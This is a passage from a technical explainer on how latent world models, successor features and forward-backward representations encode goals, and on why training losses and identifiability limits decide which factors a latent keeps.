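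The mask depends on those labels. An encoder trained without them, such as LeWorldModel's, may spread the cube's position across many numbers, in which case no choice of zeros and ones will isolate it.

### Successor features

A weighting can also replace the goal latent altogether. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward of the form r = φ·w, where φ is a list of features and w holds the weights. An agent that knows how much reward each action will eventually bring can simply take the best one. For a fixed policy π, this quantity is the action value Q, the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less:

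Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γ φ₂·w + γ² φ₃·w + …]

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

The vector ψ holds the successor features, which predict how much of each feature the policy will collect in future. Learning ψ takes a lot of experience, but ψ doesn't depend on the goal. When the goal changes, the agent only has to multiply ψ by the new w.

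Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry. Suppose that from its current state, one policy will collect 3 units of water and 1 of food, and another will collect 1 of water and 4 of food. When the animal wants only water, the weights on water and food are (1, 0), so the first policy is worth 3 and the second 1. When it wants only food, the weights are (0, 1), and the policies are worth 1 and 4. The agent can switch between the policies without learning anything new. If in every state it picks the action with the highest value under any of its known policies, a theorem guarantees that it does at least as well as the best of those policies, apart from a penalty for errors in the estimated values.

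Later systems train one policy network that takes w as an input, drawing w at random during training. Given a new reward, they fit w by least squares to a sample of states and their rewards. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the fit is exact, and the policy optimal in theory, if some weighted sum of the features reproduces the reward.

Many ordinary goals lie outside that span. If the features are a dot's coordinates x and y, then w can express "further right" or "further up and to the left", but no weights make the reward highest in the middle of the room. One extra feature would fix this, as expanding the squared distance to a point g shows:

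−‖s − g‖² = 2g·s − ‖s‖² − ‖g‖²

The last term is constant, so once x² + y² is added to the features x and y, the weights (2g_x, 2g_y, −1) express the goal of being at g. But someone has to include the right feature before training. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) reports that successor features can fail with features from a generic encoder, even when the encoder has learned reasonable features such as the (x, y) position. The only features that worked reliably in those tests were smooth patterns computed from which states tend to follow which.

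### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, found a way to learn the features along with the policies. Their starting point is the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Multiplying visits by rewards gives the action value:

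Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′

This already separates the environment from the goal, but M is a vast table, and every policy has its own. Touati and Ollivier approximate it by an inner product of two learned vectors with d numbers each:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, w)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here w is a task vector that selects the policy, and ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. The forward vector F summarises where the policy leads from the present state, and the backward vector B describes s′ as a place to arrive at. Together they form a kind of world model that predicts long-run visits without generating the steps in between. Substituting the approximation into the formula for Q gives

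Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, w)·w_r, where w_r = E[r(s) B(s)]

The average runs over the training data. It turns any reward function into d numbers, however many states there are.

Finally, training defines the policy for w as the one that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, w)·w. When w equals w_r, this expression is the policy's own action value, so the policy always takes the action with the highest value under itself. By a result of Bellman's, such a policy is optimal. If the approximation of M is exact, this holds for every bounded reward. At test time the system computes w_r and acts, without the thousands of imagined plans that LeWorldModel needs.

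The user can then combine goals by adding and subtracting task vectors. The task vector for reaching a state g is B(g). To reach g while avoiding a state h, the user subtracts a multiple of B(h) from B(g). A goal photograph can't specify a state to avoid along the route. To reach the nearer of two equally good targets, the user adds their task vectors, whereas averaging two goal latents could send a planner to a spot between the targets. Adding task vectors works because rewards add, and F still computes a separate policy for each combined vector. Touati and Ollivier showed successful runs in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man, but for these combined goals they gave examples, not success rates.

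### Rewards that a task vector misses

Compressing a reward function into d numbers loses information. Touati and Ollivier write, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." For example, if two neighbouring squares occur equally often in the data and have almost the same vector B, a reward of +1 on one and −1 on the other nearly cancels in the average, so the task vector is close to the one for no reward.

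The approximation tends to keep long-range structure and blur local detail. In a small maze with four rooms, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, while d = 75 represented the reward's location noticeably more sharply. About 100 numbers were enough for navigation in Ms. Pac-Man, but B received only the position of the player's character there, so the system had a narrower range of rewards to represent.

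*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite in a continuous world. With any smaller d, the error in the predicted optimal value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier's guarantee is compatible with this because it limits the loss in proportion to the error in approximating M.

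Zheng and colleagues also found a problem with training. F has to predict where a policy leads, but F also defines the policy, so the target changes as F learns. In a world with three states and three actions, the method had not converged to a correct solution after 100,000 training steps. Their remedy, one-step FB, trains F to predict where the behaviour in the recordings leads. That behaviour is fixed, so the target no longer changes. The resulting policy is a single step of improvement on the recorded behaviour. One-step FB converged in the three-state world, though it may fall short where the best policy is several steps of improvement away.

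They compared both versions with five other methods that also take new goals without retraining, and reimplemented all of them because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results. In this selection from their results, the first three rows use a different scale from the last three:

| Test | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
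| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |

In the first three tests, the agent is rewarded for moving a simulated body in particular ways, and task vectors do well except on Walker. In the others, the agent has to reach a particular state. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such a goal is hard for their method because the task vector then comes from a single B(g). Some of the better methods on these tests explicitly learn a distance to the goal.

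### Task vectors on a real robot

Task vectors have also had their clearest practical success in movement. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a forward-backward model that controls a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The same trained model accepts a reward, a target pose or a motion to copy. *CrossBFM* (2026) explains how models of this kind convert each input into a task vector. For a reward, they take a reward-weighted sum of B over sampled states; for a target pose, B of that pose; and for a motion, the sum of B over its next few frames. Each result is then projected onto the set of valid task vectors.

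The robot's B takes only the state of the robot's own body as input, such as joint positions and velocities. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026), which uses this kind of controller for tasks with doors and cubes, points out that a reward for opening a door is therefore not a function of B's inputs. Neither a larger d nor any amount of extra training on the same inputs would help.

Some objectives cannot be expressed as a per-state reward, so encoding them with B fails even when B receives everything relevant. An example is spreading time evenly over all the rooms of a building, where the value of visiting a room depends on how often the agent has visited the others. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that a standard forward-backward model may have no policy that solves such problems, even if its representation is exact.

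A task vector is also a single command for the whole task, but opening a door and walking through it requires two effects in sequence. *Latent Jacobian Steer* therefore searches for suitable commands directly, without using F and B, and checks in a simulator what each command does to the door or the cube.

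## What compression keeps and what it discards

A forward-backward model cannot represent a reward for opening a door if its backward network never receives the door's state. An encoder whose input image shows the door can still discard that information, because what an encoder keeps depends on the training loss.

Suppose that two situations s₁ and s₂ differ only in whether a door is locked, and that the encoder gives both the same latent z. Any cost J that a planner computes from the latent then has the same value for both:

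J(enc(s₁)) = J(z) = J(enc(s₂))

This holds whether J is a distance to a goal latent, a score along a direction, a weighted sum or a neural network trained on human judgements. The user has to change the encoder or give the planner another input, because neither a longer search nor a better cost function will help. A partial exception is a cost function over the whole path, which can separate the two situations if they came about differently, for instance if an earlier latent encodes a hand turning the key.

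Encoders probably rarely map two different situations to exactly the same latent. But if locking the door moves the latent by 0.01 and the predictor's typical error is 1, whether the door is locked will have almost no effect on how the planner ranks its plans.

### Four training losses

Many world models learn by reconstruction. A decoder rebuilds the image from the latent, and training minimises the squared error over all the pixels. The encoder reduces this error most by storing whatever changes many pixels by large amounts. Leaving out a ball that covers ten pixels adds little error, so the encoder can drop it even if the whole game depends on it. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) describes the disappearance of small objects as a known weakness of reconstruction.

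LeWorldModel and other JEPAs use a latent prediction loss, which compares the predicted latent with the next latent. The encoder lowers this loss by storing factors whose next values can be predicted from the current latent and the action. Because the regulariser fixes how widely the latents spread, a factor's size in the image matters much less, as long as the encoder can detect it.

A third option is to train on rewards. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays chess, Go and Atari games, encodes the current state as z⁰, and its predictor computes latents z¹ to z^K for the next K actions. From each latent, the system estimates the reward, the value (the expected total of future rewards) and which moves are worth trying. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that the targets for the value estimates come from a tree search over possible moves. With squared errors for simplicity, and without the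 term for the moves, the loss is

loss = Σₖ (r̃(zᵏ) − rₜ₊ₖ)² + (v(zᵏ) − vₜ₊ₖ)²

where r̃ and v are the estimates, and rₜ₊ₖ and vₜ₊ₖ are their targets. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the predicted latent has no target of its own. It can omit anything about the next state that doesn't affect these estimates.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this approach a theory. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of v at the next state:

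(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in the set. For example, if every policy in the set always turns left, a model may be completely wrong about right turns. Grimm argues that a model with limited capacity should use it for what planning needs, and that this can make models simpler without reducing performance.

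Bisimulation instead specifies which states an encoder may merge. According to the definition in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both, and the same probability of landing in each group of bisimilar states. Exact matches are rare, so researchers use a distance. For a fixed policy it is

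d(s, t) = c_R |r_s − r_t| + c_T W(P_s, P_t)

The term W compares the next-state distributions P_s and P_t. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must move to turn one into the other. The constant c_T is below 1, so differences further in the future count for less. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual training method, which penalises the squared gap between d and the distance between the two latents.

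Bisimulation distinguishes more states than value does. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing now and 1/γ at the next step. Both have a value of 1, but they are not bisimilar. *MICo* (2021) notes that bisimulation distances contain information that value functions lack and bound the difference between two states' optimal values. Merging two states at distance zero therefore cannot hide a difference in optimal value.

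Value equivalence and bisimulation both need a reward before training starts. This removes much of the appeal of latent goals, which is that a user can choose the goal afterwards.

### A world with three factors

To see how the losses differ, suppose the world consists of three independent, normally distributed factors. A is the position of a robot's arm, B is the brightness of a lamp that flickers almost at random, and C is the position of a small, slow needle on a gauge. The encoder is linear and can output only two numbers.

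| Factor | Variance | Correlation ρ from one step to the next | Reconstruction error if dropped | Prediction error if kept, 1 − ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (arm) | 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.19 |
| B (lamp) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| C (needle) | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Dropping a factor adds its variance to the reconstruction error. The best code therefore keeps A and B, which leaves an error of 0.01. Keeping A and C would leave an error of 1.

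For latent prediction, we assume the regulariser whitens the latents, so the two numbers are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. To keep C, the encoder must then multiply it by 10, so the needle's small size no longer matters. The best prediction of a rescaled factor has an error of 1 − ρ². Keeping A and C gives a total error of 0.31, compared with 1.18 for A and B and 1.11 for B and C. No mixture of the three factors gives a lower total, although any rotation of A and C gives the same one.

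The goals that latents can express therefore depend on the training loss, even in the same world. If the user wants the robot to press a button whenever the needle is high, no objective defined on the reconstruction latents can express this, because they don't encode the needle. The prediction latents have the same problem if the robot should press the button when the lamp is bright.

Now let the reward at each step equal B. The value of a state is B(1 + 0.1γ + 0.01γ² + …), or B/(1 − 0.1γ), so one latent number is enough to predict reward and value. With γ = 0.9, c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, the bisimulation distance between two states is about 1.1 times their difference in B. Under both losses, the encoder can discard the arm and the needle. If the reward were C instead, it could discard the arm and the lamp.

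Pendharkar (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, training the same encoder with several losses. The images were 12 pixels square, with a predictable moving pattern and a small corner patch. A coin flip set the patch at every step, and the patch determined which action would earn a reward. After training, a linear probe could read the patch every time from the reconstruction latents, but only 51% of the time from the prediction latents, where guessing gives 50%. Giving the predictor the actions raised this to 52%.

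Adding a loss based on reward brought the probe back to 100%. Labelling only 2% of the steps with rewards brought it to 77%. The reward-trained encoder dropped features unrelated to reward, while reconstruction kept those too. Pendharkar deliberately used tiny artificial worlds, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

### Factors that predict one another

Ranking factors by 1 − ρ² works in the example because they are independent. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, show that in general an ideally trained JEPA selects a set of features together. Among the sets S that fit into the latent, it picks the one whose present values carry the most information about its own next values:

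maximise I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the paper's example, a cyclist waits at a traffic light that changes at random. Nobody can predict the light's next colour, but its present colour helps predict whether the cyclist will move. So if the latent includes the cyclist, it may be worth including the light too.

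To test this, they trained JEPAs with only three latent numbers on scenes containing a two-colour light and two pictures, one of which changed at each step. The light's next colour was always a coin flip, but they varied how often its present colour determined which picture would change. The more often it did, the better a probe could read the light from the latent. In Pendharkar's world the patch predicted nothing else in the image, so storing it had no benefit to outweigh the drawback.

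One feature can also displace another from a latent. Levy and colleagues used two separate pairs of pictures that competed for the same latent, and made one picture in a pair a better predictor of its partner. The latent came to represent that pair better and the other pair worse, although the other pair had not changed. So how well a latent can express a goal about one object may depend on what else appears in the training recordings.

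### Slow features

A factor that stays constant throughout a recording has ρ = 1, so its prediction error is zero. The 2022 paper on slow features tested this with short videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. When the noise changed in every frame, JEPAs located the dot at least as well as models trained by reconstruction. When each video kept a single noise pattern, the JEPAs failed to locate the dot, while the reconstruction models still located it unless the noise was much brighter than the dot.

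*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* explains why regularisation doesn't prevent this. If the encoder copies some of the fixed background noise into the latent, the next latent is identical to the present one, so the prediction error is zero. Because the noise differs at random between videos, the latents are also as spread out as the regulariser requires. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the latent contains nothing about the dot. The paper suggests that a model trained on dashboard videos might learn the clouds and ignore the traffic.

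In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in LeWorldModel. They trained it on a simulated game of Pong with six variables, not counting velocities, far fewer than the 192 numbers in the latent. They then used powerful nonlinear probes to try to recover the variables from the latent. On their error scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The error was 0.003 for the slowly changing score and 0.999 for the fast-moving ball. With an untrained encoder with random weights, the error for the ball was only 0.14, so training had removed information about the ball.

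The goal "a higher score" still has a latent in this model, but because the model doesn't encode the ball, the predictor can't identify which bat movements will raise the score.

Tuning the settings for Pong reduced the ball's error to 0.16, so part of the problem was poor settings. But in a simulated golf game, the ball's error was still 0.91 after tuning. Karmann and colleagues then added a second encoder for the pixel difference between consecutive frames. Another network predicts this encoding from the latents of the two frames, so leaving a moving object out of the latents increases the loss. The ball's error fell to 0.005 in Pong and 0.033 in golf.

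### Rotation in the cube task

LeWorldModel also loses information on the cube task, one of its standard benchmarks. After training the model, Maes and colleagues trained a decoder to turn its predicted latents into pictures. The pictures show the scene's layout and the cube's movement correctly, but the gripper's angle blurs as the model predicts further ahead.

The problem starts in LeWorldModel's encoder. A linear probe's estimates of the gripper's position have a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, but for the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis the correlation is only 0.12, and a nonlinear probe reaches only 0.21. A linear probe on DINO-WM's frozen encoder reaches 0.83 for the same rotation. Both systems do badly on the cube's rotation, where even nonlinear probes reach just 0.16 for LeWorldModel and 0.30 for DINO-WM. Given a goal photograph of the cube turned by 45 degrees,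 neither system would probably match the rotation. The benchmark's success rates don't reflect this because they count only the cube's position.

Discarding detail can also improve planning. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suspect that reconstruction made the encoder store visual details irrelevant to control. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

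### What MuZero's model can evaluate

A model trained to predict reward and value should be more reliable for the policies it learned from than for others. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) tested this and found that MuZero's model evaluates unseen policies poorly, which limits how much planning can improve on MuZero's existing policy. MuZero performs well anyway, partly because its learned policy guides the search towards moves where the model is more accurate.

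This protection depends on keeping the same goal. Suppose someone used a MuZero model trained to win at chess to keep as many pawns as possible instead. The search would have to evaluate moves that the old policy avoids, using latents that may omit pawns wherever they don't affect the game's result.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examines five agents that had learned to play Pong well with the help of their own world models. The experimenters froze each model and let an outside policy play inside it, choosing an action from each generated frame. They did not use the agent's own policy because it had developed together with the model. The generated games contained errors in whether objects were visible, how the ball moved and how the game responded to actions. The experimenters judged these errors by eye and trained each agent only once, but the same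 kinds of failure recurred across the models. An agent's high score is therefore weak evidence that its world model would serve a different goal.

### Too few dimensions

An encoder with too few latent dimensions could store every factor roughly or some factors well. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) used LeJEPA, the training method behind LeWorldModel's regulariser, to test which happens. They created a world with eight independent factors, scrambled them with a nonlinear function and varied M, the number of latent dimensions. They measured how much of the variation in the factors a linear formula could recover.

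| Latent numbers M | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M/8 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Variation recovered | 24% | 49% | 74% | 99% |

The averages alone fit either possibility, but the results for individual factors show that the encoder recovered M of them well and the rest poorly. In another world with two factors, an encoder with one latent number kept one factor and discarded the other.

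All eight factors had the same step-to-step correlation, 0.95, so the loss did not favor any of them. Klindt and colleagues do not explain what determines which ones the latent keeps. A latent that supports most goals well may therefore still be useless for a particular one.

### Superposition

Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works best when few features are present at once.

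The simplest case has three features in a plane, with directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ at 120 degrees to each other. Suppose they stand for the numbers of cups, plates and books on a table. The latent is z = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + x₃u₃, and a linear probe reads each feature by taking the inner product of z with its direction. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, the reading for cups is

u₁·z = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

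Adding one cup raises the reading for cups by 1 and lowers the readings for plates and books by 0.5 each. If the cup is the only object on the table, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinear reader that replaces negative values with zero recovers the correct counts. If the table holds one of each object, all three readings are 0, and the latent is the same as for an empty table. By the opening argument, any cost function on the latent then gives both tables the same value.

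Superposition also affects goals that the latent can express. A planner trying to raise the reading for cups can add a cup, which raises it by 1, or remove a plate, which raises it by 0.5. If removing plates is easier, the planner may clear the table of plates without adding any cups.

Features interfere less in larger spaces. Two random directions in 192 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.07, so one feature barely disturbs another, but the disturbances add up when many features are present. In the experiment with eight factors, every factor varied at every step, which gives superposition little advantage over dropping some of them. Klindt and colleagues list the question of when these encoders use superposition as unsolved.

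### Do larger models solve this?

Larger models may partly solve these problems because they have room to discard less. Klindt and colleagues recovered all eight factors once the latent had eight numbers. DINO-WM retains the gripper's rotation, and its encoder had far more training data and has a much larger output than LeWorldModel's.

But limited latent size doesn't explain several of the failures above. LeWorldModel lost the ball in Pong even though it had 192 numbers to encode six variables. When Pendharkar widened the prediction latent from 16 numbers to 1,024, the probe's accuracy on the corner patch rose only from 51% to 56%.

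The three-factor world suggests one reason. A nonlinear encoder can fill extra latent numbers with functions of factors it has already stored. Klindt and colleagues show that if a Gaussian factor has a step-to-step correlation of ρ, its degree-d polynomial components have a correlation of ρᵈ. For the needle, C, the second-degree component has a correlation of 0.94², or 0.88, far above the 0.1 of the lamp, B. If we also count products of such components, more than 400 functions of A and C are easier to predict than B. If the latents only have to be uncorrelated with variance 1, storing any of these functions reduces the loss more than storing B.

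LeWorldModel's regulariser is stricter because it requires a fully Gaussian distribution. A code that contained both C and its square would violate this requirement, but training meets it only approximately. When Klindt and colleagues gave encoders more latent numbers than there were factors, the extra numbers encoded nonlinear functions of the factors in one test world and collapsed in another.

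Surplus numbers can also fill with noise. Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, argue that the regulariser promotes variation even in directions that carry no signal. When they let the planner compare latents along only some of the 192 directions in a frozen LeWorldModel, a small number of directions was enough to match the full latent on most tasks. Push-T needed all 192, and Maes and colleagues likewise saw Push-T success fall when they trained with fewer than about 184 numbers.

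For models trained on value, making the network larger does not add to what training requires it to predict. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the training requirement includes more policies and functions, and that only the true model remains in the limit.

A large enough model with a broad enough loss could in principle avoid merging any two situations a user cares to distinguish. But its latents would also contain many differences the user doesn't care about, and the usual terminal cost would count them all. Fu and colleagues compress again for this reason. They project the output of a frozen visual encoder to a smaller latent and train part of that latent to match measurements of the robot's own state, such as joint positions and the gripper's pose. The designers therefore have to decide in advance which measurements future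 goals will need.

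## Why latent axes need not match human quantities

Suppose an encoder discards nothing, so a good enough probe can read every factor from the latent. A user might still want to state a goal by naming a coordinate, such as "raise the first latent number and leave the rest alone". That works only if training has made the first number represent a single quantity the user cares about.

Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different settings θ of its parameters never produce the same distribution P of data:

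P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ only if θ₁ = θ₂

In one example, a computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. Because this ambiguity comes from the model itself, neither more data nor a better estimation method can tell the two cases apart.

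### Grades of identifiability

Training can't be expected to recover the factors perfectly, because nothing in it indicates which factor a person would list first. Researchers therefore grade a result by the transformation it leaves undetermined between the list of true factors, s, and the latent, z.

| Factors recovered up to | Relation | What works as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth distortion | z = h(s), with h invertible | The exact goal point |
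| A linear map | z = As | Also offsets and weighted sums |
| A rotation | z = Qs, with QᵀQ = I | Also distances |
| Relabelling and sign | zᵢ = ±sⱼ | Also single latent numbers |

*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the weakest grade. If we call the two factors position and lighting, the latent's first number is position plus the square of lighting, and its second is lighting. The scenes (2, 1) and (2, 2) then have latents (3, 1) and (6, 2), so the first number doubles even though the object hasn't moved. No information is lost, because subtracting the square of the second number from the first gives the position.

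A linear map rules out such curves. The encoding then meets the affine condition, so an offset computed in one scene works in every other. Distances can still be misleading, because a linear map can stretch some quantities more than others. If it multiplies position by 10 and leaves lighting unchanged, a plan that misses the target position by 1 has a squared latent distance of 100 from the goal, while a plan that misses the target lighting by 3 has a squared distance of 9. A rotation (here including reflections) avoids this problem too, because it stretches nothing.

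### Why separate images are not enough

The oldest results concern linear mixing, where each sensor records a weighted sum of the factors, x = As. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) explains that some ambiguity is unavoidable, because doubling a factor and halving its weights leaves the data unchanged, as does listing the factors in another order. These ambiguities are mostly harmless, but Gaussian factors add a worse one. If they are independent and have variance 1, their joint density is proportional to exp(−‖s‖²/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotating the factors therefore leaves their distribution unchanged, so no observation can distinguish the original factors from rotated ones.

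Other distributions don't have this symmetry. Two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square, and a rotated square has its corners in different places. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent quantities usually looks more Gaussian than its parts, so independent component analysis searches for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof that this works to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. The method doesn't help with LeWorldModel, because the model's regulariser pushes the latents towards a round Gaussian distribution, which looks the same in every direction.

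Cameras mix factors nonlinearly, and under general nonlinear mixing even non-Gaussian factors are not identifiable from separate samples. Darmois's construction shows why. Given two measured quantities, x₁ and x₂, it replaces x₁ by its percentile, then replaces x₂ by its percentile among observations with the same x₁. The second percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the first one is, so the two are independent. This works on any smoothly distributed data, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that it yields independent components even when the true factors were dependent. If x₁ is position plus brightness, the first component is the percentile of that sum. Starting from x₂ instead usually gives a different pair, which is also independent.

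*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a second construction, which moves points without changing their distribution. For instance, it can rotate each point of a round cloud about the centre by an angle that grows with the point's distance from the centre. Each ring maps onto itself, so the cloud looks the same, but the straight axes become spirals.

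*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a general theorem. A representation is disentangled if changing one true factor changes only one number in it. Suppose a world has a vector s of two or more independent factors with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(s) has the same distribution as s, although every component of f(s) depends on every component of s. A world with factors f(s) can produce exactly the same images as the world with factors s, so a method that uses only images can't distinguish them. But a latent that is disentangled for one world is thoroughly mixed for the other.

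They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no way to pick out the good models without labels, and they could not confirm that disentangled models need fewer examples to learn later tasks.

The theorem covers arbitrary worlds and learners with no built-in preferences. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes, real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors anyway. The theorem also concerns unordered images, whereas a world model learns from sequences. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, the nonlinear problem can be solved by using time structure or another observed variable that changes the factors' distribution.

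### When only a rotation remains

Klindt and colleagues used time structure to prove a much stronger result for LeJEPA. Their world has N independent factors, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. From one view to the next, every factor keeps a share ρ of its value and receives fresh Gaussian noise η:

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

An unknown and possibly very nonlinear process turns the factors into images. The encoder outputs N numbers, and h is the combined map from factors to latents. Training minimises the average of ‖h(s′) − h(s)‖² while requiring the latents to have a standard Gaussian distribution. By the theorem, this loss can't fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only if h(s) = Qs for some rotation Q.

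The proof starts by expanding the square. Each latent number has variance 1, so

loss = 2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(s′) hᵢ(s)]

Minimising the loss therefore means making each latent number correlate as strongly as possible with its own next value. A linear function of the factors has correlation ρ with its next value, but a polynomial component of degree d has only ρᵈ. For example, under the transition rule, the average of s′² − 1 given s is ρ²(s² − 1), so the quadratic s² − 1 has correlation ρ².

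Any latent number is a blend of such parts, with shares of variance w₁, w₂, w₃, … that add up to 1. Its correlation between views is w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …, which equals ρ only if w₁ = 1. With ρ = 0.9, a latent number with a fifth of its variance from a quadratic part has a correlation of 0.882 instead of 0.9. Any nonlinear part lowers the correlation, so the optimum is linear. The latents must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, and rotations are the only linear maps that preserve this. The spirals preserve the round cloud, but they are not optimal because they lower the correlation between views.

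Real training stops short of the optimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bounded the error. Let δ be the excess loss and ε the departure of the latents' covariance from the ideal. Then some rotation Q satisfies

E‖h(s) − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.11. With ρ = 0.999 and the same excess, it is about 90, which is too large to guarantee anything for a handful of factors. The loss is nearly insensitive to nonlinearity when the views are almost identical, as consecutive video frames are.

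The simulation results match the theorem. A linear formula applied to the encoder's output recovered over 99.9% of the variation in up to 2,048 factors, and in 4,096 once the researchers enlarged the training batches. The same kind of formula recovered under 80% when applied to the scrambled observations. In these runs, the encoder's architecture matched the scrambling function, so the encoder was certainly able to undo the scrambling.

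Unlike this setting, LeWorldModel has actions and a predictor. Adding a predictor to the simulations left recovery at about 0.99, but there is no proof that recovery must stay this high. A flexible predictor could in principle absorb a distortion in the encoder without raising the loss.

### Why the factors have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues proved that if every optimal encoder is linear, in a world with independent factors, additive noise and a stable distribution, then the factors must be Gaussian. The Gaussian is therefore the only distribution that allows recovery in this setting, even though it is the one distribution that prevents recovery in linear independent component analysis.

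The argument concerns the feature φ of a single factor that changes most slowly, because that is what the loss rewards. If the factor has density p and K measures the strength of the noise, this feature satisfies

(K p φ′)′ / p = −λφ

for some positive λ. Suppose φ is a straight line, φ = as + b. The equation then becomes K (log p)′ = −λ(s + b/a). Integrating gives a log p that is a downward parabola, and only the Gaussian has that.

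For other distributions, the slowest feature still always rises or always falls as the factor increases, but not in a straight line. Suppose a dot wanders at random between two walls a distance L apart and spends equal time everywhere. Its slowest feature is φ = cos(πs/L), which is nearly flat at the walls. Moving the dot by a tenth of the distance between the walls changes this feature about six times as much in the middle as next to a wall, so an offset measured in the middle would be far too large for the same move near a wall.

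Besides Gaussian factors, the theorem needs the linear transition rule with the same ρ for every factor. Otherwise, as with the needle and the lamp, an encoder required only to produce uncorrelated outputs may store the square of a slow factor instead of a faster factor.

### The Reacher test

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The true factors are the shoulder and wrist angles, and the encoder outputs two numbers. In one condition, they drew the angles from a Gaussian distribution and generated pairs of views by the rule above. The linear fit between angles and latents had an R² of 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 and 0.95 at ρ = 0.99.

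In the other condition, the pairs came from 10,000 episodes in LeWorldModel's own training data, in which a trained policy moves the arm. The number of frames between the two views varied. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Frames apart | Latent predicted from angles | Shoulder read from latent | Wrist read from latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
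| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The first column of results never exceeds 0.50, but at a gap of eight frames a linear probe can still recover both angles fairly well. The latent contains the angles, but much of its variation is not a linear function of them, and a probe's score alone would not show this.

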